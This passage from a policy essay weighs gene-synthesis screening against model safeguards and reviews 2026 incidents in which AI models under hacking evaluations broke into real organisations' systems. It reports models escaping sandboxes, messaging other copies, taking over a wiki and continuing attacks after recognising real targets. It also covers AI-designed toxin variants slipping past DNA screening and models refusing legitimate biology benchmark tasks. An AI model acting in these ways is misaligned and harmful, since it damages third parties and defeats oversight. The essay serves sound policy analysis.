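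The larger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* he hoped the policy would have that effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market could also spread screening abroad. But a supplier that sells only to private customers saves money by not screening. NIST may also lack the funds for its part of the work, and a future president can revise the policy.

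Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. In February, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026) gives the sponsors' case. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

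Mandatory screening of gene-synthesis orders has unusually broad support. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did Nobel laureates, national-security experts and leaders of American DNA companies (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Several of the signatories would benefit, though that doesn't make the proposal worse. The duty would fall on another industry, not on AI companies, and DNA companies that already pay for screening would no longer have to compete with rivals that don't.

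Even advocates of screening don't expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, which could leave up to a fifth that don't.

### Can screening keep up with AI?

Screening software looks for resemblance to known hazards, but AI can design proteins that function like a known hazard without closely resembling it. In a study published in Science in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers (Wittmann and colleagues) tested whether such proteins would evade screening.

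Researchers used open-source protein-design software to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool caught only about 23%, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

The team warned the makers of the tools, and most of them issued updates. Press reports then put the improved detection rate, averaged across the tools, at 72% for the redesigned variants in general and 97% for those that computer analysis judged most likely to still work. The second figure matters more for safety, because a variant that no longer works is harmless, but it depends on the analysis being right about which ones work. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* points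 out that the researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, retested four of the updated tools under harder conditions. Two did well without changes and the other two improved after a further upgrade, but the paper still urges developing different screening methods.

This lends support to the chokepoint argument. AI design software created a gap in the screening, and the people responsible for the screening closed most of it without changing any AI model. A rule for developers of large language models would not have helped, because the design software was a different kind of AI and anyone could already download it. But a supplier whose screening software is a year out of date may miss newer threats, so a legal duty to screen needs to be backed by regular testing. The new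 American policy assigns that testing to NIST.

### Safeguards on the model

AI companies have meanwhile put controls on the models themselves. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model. It did so because its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or similar weapon, though it had not established that the model was dangerous.

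The safeguards had two parts. Separate programs called classifiers checked conversations as they took place and blocked a narrow range of dangerous help. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, since a thief could run a copy without the classifiers.

OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety policy, which triggered extra monitoring and blocking. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

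In both decisions, a model's capability triggered the rule, as it would under model-level regulation, but the companies had written the rules for themselves. Both decisions also relied on a claim about novices that nobody had tested properly in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025, but it was unclear whether access to such a model would let a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. This uncertainty led to a test of this kind.

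Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups received only safety training and four hours of instruction on how to use AI models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

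The five tasks used harmless materials and represented the steps a laboratory takes to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so.

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but with so few successes, a difference would have been hard to detect. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

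Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit from models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. If models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

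The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were ill-equipped to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with models lost some confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but weaker evidence about the people a government should worry about most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The researchers also supplied the materials, whereas a real attacker would have had to get an order past a DNA company.

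### Newer models and paper tests

Models have improved since the summer of 2025, but most of the later evidence comes from tasks done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of these tasks. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase, which is a much larger effect than any found in the laboratory. The paper's headline claim that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate is based on a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

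Models also help experts. In 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which biologists with doctorates planned a hypothetical biological attack. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though the company's assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The Boston trial suggests that a good plan is not enough to produce a working weapon, but experts already have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked.

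Safeguards can interfere with measuring any of this. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested models on biological tasks that specialists with doctorates, or equivalent experience, had five hours each to complete. Some models refused most or all of the tasks, so their scores are poor evidence of what they could do. Legitimate biologists with similar questions presumably meet the same refusals.

Developers also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Before releasing Beam in November 2026, Reflection ran a small trial to test whether Beam would help a novice plan an attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance. The comparison makes sense for a single release, since blocking Beam would achieve little if Kimi K3 is just as helpful. But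 if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, the help available can increase a little with each release without any company finding that its own model made a difference.

### Weighing the two controls

Screening has an advantage over safeguards on models because it can catch a dangerous order wherever the design came from. A DNA company can stop an order from someone who used ChatGPT, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or a textbook. Classifiers work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers.

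Safeguards on models act earlier than order screening and cover more steps. A classifier can block help with planning or laboratory technique, neither of which a DNA company ever sees. Gronvall's other criticism of the American policy is that screening misses the many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch.

Using both controls is better than using either alone, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If each stopped nine attempts in ten and they failed independently, one attempt in a hundred would get past both. But an attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids the first control altogether, so one in ten of these attempts would get through. Screening is therefore the more important control against such an attacker, and it will become more important as open-weight models improve.

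For bioweapons, Wang and colleagues would accept rules on the technology itself only if other rules proved impractical, and screening gene-synthesis orders is practical. Companies already do it, they can update the software as AI improves, and it doesn't burden the many people who use a model for something other than biology. Universal screening would also stop people who used no AI, so the case for it doesn't depend on how the argument about novices turns out.

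Removing the safeguards on models because screening exists would still be a mistake. In December 2026 the American rules are still being phased in, they leave out private buyers, and older machines remain in use. Until that changes, an AI company that drops its classifiers would be relying on screening that some orders bypass. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

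## The test incidents of 2026: harm before any product was released

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing how well the models could hack. These incidents involved no purchase that a government could have screened, as it could an order for synthetic DNA.

| Developer | Break-ins | Organisations affected | Public disclosure | Developer's explanation |
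|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face and, to a lesser extent, one other service | July 21 | The models got round the isolation of the test |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Three | July 30 | The test environment was online by mistake |
| Google | May 2026 | Three | September 18 | The model mistook real companies for test targets |

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Developers measure hacking skill with exercises in which a model has to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden text. The model works in a "sandbox", an isolated computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running many copies of its models on 898 such exercises. It had left off the safeguards used in its public products to find out what the models could do without them.

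OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model. OpenAI never intended to release this prototype, according to its technical report. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

There were 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and the copies working on them rarely gave up. On July 8 they got out onto the internet and began looking for the answers on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into its systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the copies already had the hidden text, but some had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

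Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it didn't know whose agent it was (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). OpenAI's security monitoring flagged activity inside its own network on July 19, and staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, acknowledging in that first statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact.

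OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other copies of itself, though each was supposed to work alone. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the hacking exercises. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the models crashed an internal service by overloading it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on July 7, and within a day the models were back on the internet.

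### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

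An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were online. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a flaw in what a model tries to do. It contrasts the incident with OpenAI's, in which the models had to break out of an isolated environment.

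The contrast is a fair account of how the models got online, but it is less convincing about what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Its code then ran on 15 real systems. Only the newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

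In a case similar to Anthropic's, Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Irregular ran this test too. It had invented a target company whose name matched a real internet address, and some of its test environments were online by mistake. Google said that Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real and that the companies suffered no damage. It also said it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Google had previously been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

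Even if a network mistake caused the Anthropic and Google cases, the harm also depended on the models' ability to find and enter other companies' systems without help. A weak model in the same faulty environment would have done no harm. The care a test needs therefore depends on how capable the model is, whichever explanation is right.

### Why rules on use miss these cases

None of these incidents involved a customer or a deploying organisation. The research models also had no intended purpose under EU product law, since nobody had written instructions or sales material for them. The harm occurred before the point of use, so the incidents don't meet the fourth of the five conditions for a use-level rule. They don't meet the third either, because the activity's purpose doesn't identify it as harmful. OpenAI was trying to find out how dangerous its models were, which most governments want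 developers to do.

A defender of use-level rules could reply that testing is a use, with the developer as the deployer. Legislators could then require anyone who tests AI on hacking tasks to isolate the test properly. This rule would be sensible, but it would either place the same burden on a student testing a weak model as on OpenAI or apply only to capable models, in which case capability would trigger the duty.

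The rule would also have missed the first incidents at OpenAI, because neither model involved was doing a hacking exercise. On May 8, a model in training tried to get out of its sandbox because a spreadsheet exercise depended on online files that it couldn't open. Four days later, another left the first message for other copies, asking for a missing file of protein data. To catch such cases, the rule would have to cover nearly everything a developer does internally with a capable model, which would in effect make it a model-level rule.

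The missing safeguards make the period before release more dangerous. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during these exercises and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic likewise says its release safeguards would have blocked what its models did. A law that applies only from release therefore doesn't cover the period when a model has the fewest restraints.

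The incidents are also a problem for model-level rules, because a law that makes developers measure hacking ability also makes them run more tests of this kind, often with the safeguards off. Like Germany's 50.2 hertz rule, such a law could create a new danger unless it also required developers to contain the tests.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a model under test?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these. The EU's duties for model developers might cover them, but lawyers disagree about whether those duties apply before a model is on sale.

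The European Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. On this reading, the rules cover a test in the middle of development.

The opposing argument is based on the Act being a product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing something on the market and putting it into service. He sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still under test. The Act also exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),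 published by the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny, quotes him as adding that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower theory, under which the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

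These two official positions are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply from the start of training, the Commission shouldn't need an escape before it can act. The lifecycle argument works best for a model on its way to market, since a company that sells a model can reasonably be required to show that it managed the risks while building it, and less well for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The escape theory would cover the prototype, but it relies on the effects of the incident, and Scannell objects that effects don't amount to putting a model into service.

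The Commission may find it easier to act over GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model took part in the break-in, and it was already on the market, so OpenAI presumably had duties for it whatever the prototype's status. But if Scannell is right about the prototype, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house for years and have no duties under the Act for what the model did there.

### The first enforcement steps

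The Commission could not have acted on its own interpretation in time because, as Tech Policy Press points out, its power to investigate and fine developers began only days after OpenAI's disclosure.

According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a serious incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

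In a separate case that spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5 and later filed a report with the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not give the date of the report, although the Act requires reports "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. Even a conscientious company might therefore have been unsure when to report it.

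By late September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers. On October 14 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

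The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would test the exemption directly. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law, and its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

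### Hacking law and liability

Hacking is already a crime and people can sue a company that harms them, so many advocates of use-level rules would say no new law is needed. Two cases in San Francisco are testing how far existing law goes.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on two California laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The state's computer-crime statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, and a law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

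The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove "knowingly". Removing one defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the models were doing to Hugging Face, though the plaintiffs can point to the warnings in May and June. European liability law may favour developers more on this point. Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

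California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and he accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. The Anthropic and Google cases partly support that reply, but neither company has described a series of missed warnings like OpenAI's.

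Hacking was already illegal when the break-ins happened, but the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it can foresee the harm and expects someone to find out. Anthropic didn't know in April that its test was online. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion, so they couldn't have sued until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic looked only because of OpenAI's public disclosure.

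By June 27, OpenAI's staff knew that models in the hacking exercises were misusing internal systems, but they let the run continue. A company more afraid of a lawsuit might have stopped it. The California cases could make developers more cautious in future, whoever wins.

The evidence for a specific duty to monitor tests is better. OpenAI already had software that read the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied this to the hacking exercises. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Under rules that it set itself and can change, OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training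 or tests. It also expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Monitoring combined with prompt reporting might also have protected the companies that Gemini entered. If someone had spotted the April break-in during Anthropic's tests and told the contractor, Irregular, it could have checked its other environments before Google's test in May. The EU's duties for model developers didn't prevent these incidents either, but they haven't been fairly tested, because nobody could enforce them until about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

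## California and Congress: rules for developers of the most capable models

OpenAI's new rules for monitoring its tests are voluntary. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made safety rules compulsory for developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since passed narrower laws, and Congress is debating whether to replace them.

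### SB 1047 and the veto

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. No model was that large at the time, according to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to guard against its theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the developer could not have released it, or used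 it internally except for training, testing and legal compliance. The developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it "reasonable" and "light-touch" (Fortune (2024)). Supporters said that it dealt only with extreme risks and left out the vast majority of startups. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose startup had raised $230 million, argued that it would harm American innovation (Fortune (2024)). Several Democratic members of the House of Representatives also opposed it, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create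 first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, surveys criticisms of the bill. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that it should have targeted bad acts instead of development, which is the standard argument for use-level rules. Others worried about its effect on open-weight models. The duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled, but before publishing the weights, the developer still had to judge what other people might do by modifying them.

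Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mainly objects that the bill covered both too little and too much. Newsom argues that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objects that the bill ignored whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments" and set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

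The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version of the bill that partly addressed the first objection by also covering models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as those above the compute limit. *Boiler Wrecks* reports that legislators had deleted this clause by the summer of 2024 under political pressure. The $100 million minimum would have narrowed the bill further each year as training costs fell, because a state agency could have updated the compute figure but not the dollar figure. The note cites a projection that training with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million by 2029.

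The second objection is weaker. The duties would have applied to the developer, once for each model, so a business that used a covered model to write emails would have had none. A law limited to high-risk settings would also miss someone who gets an ordinary chatbot to help with an attack. Newsom has a point about indirect effects, since a developer that withheld a model for fear of a lawsuit would withhold it from everyone.

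Newsom remained open to some rules for developers. In his veto message, he accepted that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting and may have to act alone if Congress does nothing. After the veto he convened a group of experts, and Wiener based his next bill on their June 2025 report.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as much narrower than its predecessor in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill's main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks and how they protect their unreleased models from theft. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk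 as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The company must follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the company normally sends the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. Smaller companies above the compute limit only have to publish a short report on each model. Companies in both groups must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

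New York's RAISE Act imposes largely the same duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals, notes that New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. Large developers must also keep New York informed about who owns them. In 2026 Illinois passed a third law of this kind, which also requires independent audits.

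California and New York require a company to explain its precautions but set no standard for how good they must be. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Legislators also dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives xAI as an example of what this permits. Musk, its founder, often warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, yet xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory account of its precautions.

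SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under the fourth category, and it is debatable whether the models' behaviour met that test. SB 1047 would have fitted the case better because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. A report on the escape in May might have led someone outside OpenAI to ask questions before July, although reporting would not have prevented the break-in.

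### Regulating the company

Under the state laws, a developer's duties already depend on both the compute used to train its models and its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make those duties depend mainly on the company rather than its models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion last year on research and development (R&D) for general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much this year.

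They reject use as the trigger for regulation partly because some dangers arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users can seldom detect this, let alone fix it. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Social media algorithms influence who sees a job advertisement, so a business might have needed an assessment just to post one.

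They also see problems with laws triggered by a model's properties. Training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, and if duties depended directly on dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Legislators would also have to define when a modified model counts as a new one. A company-based law could avoid that question by requiring regular reports on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in whatever the company is training, storing or using.

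Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might combine a capable agent with a weaker model that contains dangerous biological information. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, which US law regulates largely as companies. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

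The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for entity-based rules. European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to an OpenAI prototype that was never meant for sale. An entity-based rule would avoid this question, because OpenAI would have duties for everything it did with its models.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that companies spending far less than $1 billion could build models that help with biological weapons if dangerous capabilities become cheap. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical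 infrastructure.

This second objection has become more pressing since they wrote in 2025, because open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones at hacking. Their sample definition also covers only R&D on broadly capable models, so it would miss the small, specialised models that worried Newsom. An entity-based rule is therefore better suited to dangers inside the leading companies than to dangers that spread as a capability spreads.

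### The federal proposals of 2026

The federal government has already controlled access to a model without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. According to Bullock, in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, with no due process. Anthropic has since released later versions. Bullock doesn't say whether the decision was right, but he thinks it shows why Congress should write proper rules.

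Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three proposals show how differently a federal law could define the developers it covers:

| Proposal | What triggers the duties | Effect on state law | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | Overrides state rules on model development for three years | Discussion draft published June 4 |
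| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Substantial spending on AI R&D, with duties that vary by company size | Sets uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules | Introduced in the House July 23 |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled by late September |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. Much of it would make the frameworks and incident reports required by state laws federal requirements. Its definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm, so it might have covered the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than SB 53 does. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million a day, so a developer that went 100 days without a required framework could owe $100 million.

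The draft's most important addition is a system of licensed auditors, who would judge every six months whether large developers' precautions against catastrophe were adequate. Under the Illinois law, developers pay their own auditors and the standards are vague, which Bullock expects to favour the auditors who cause the least trouble. The federal draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, set minimum standards, police conflicts of interest and revoke licences. But the consequences of a bad audit are unclear. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor but perhaps not for ignoring one, a weakness that New York City's bias audits share.

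According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. It keeps the model reports, audits and incident reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor stressing that the bill targets a "handful of companies". The bill ties coverage to R&D spending, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

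The Senate draft would go furthest. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in court. Of the three, only this draft bases its rules on capability itself, so someone would have to measure it, and the senators had not decided who would run the tests.

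Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed her own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the states' rules. He argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

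House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by the end of that month it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. Like the gene-synthesis bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

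### Federal rules for development, state rules for use

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of federal control have since proposed splitting authority between the states and the federal government. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a White House framework of March 2026 that would let states keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection but bar them from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The Great American AI Act would similarly bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but they could still regulate what people do with it after release.

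This division makes sense because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily follow 50 different sets of training rules. Bullock adds that no state agency can match the federal government's experience in writing complex technical regulations. States, meanwhile, already deal with the employers, schools and clinics that use AI.

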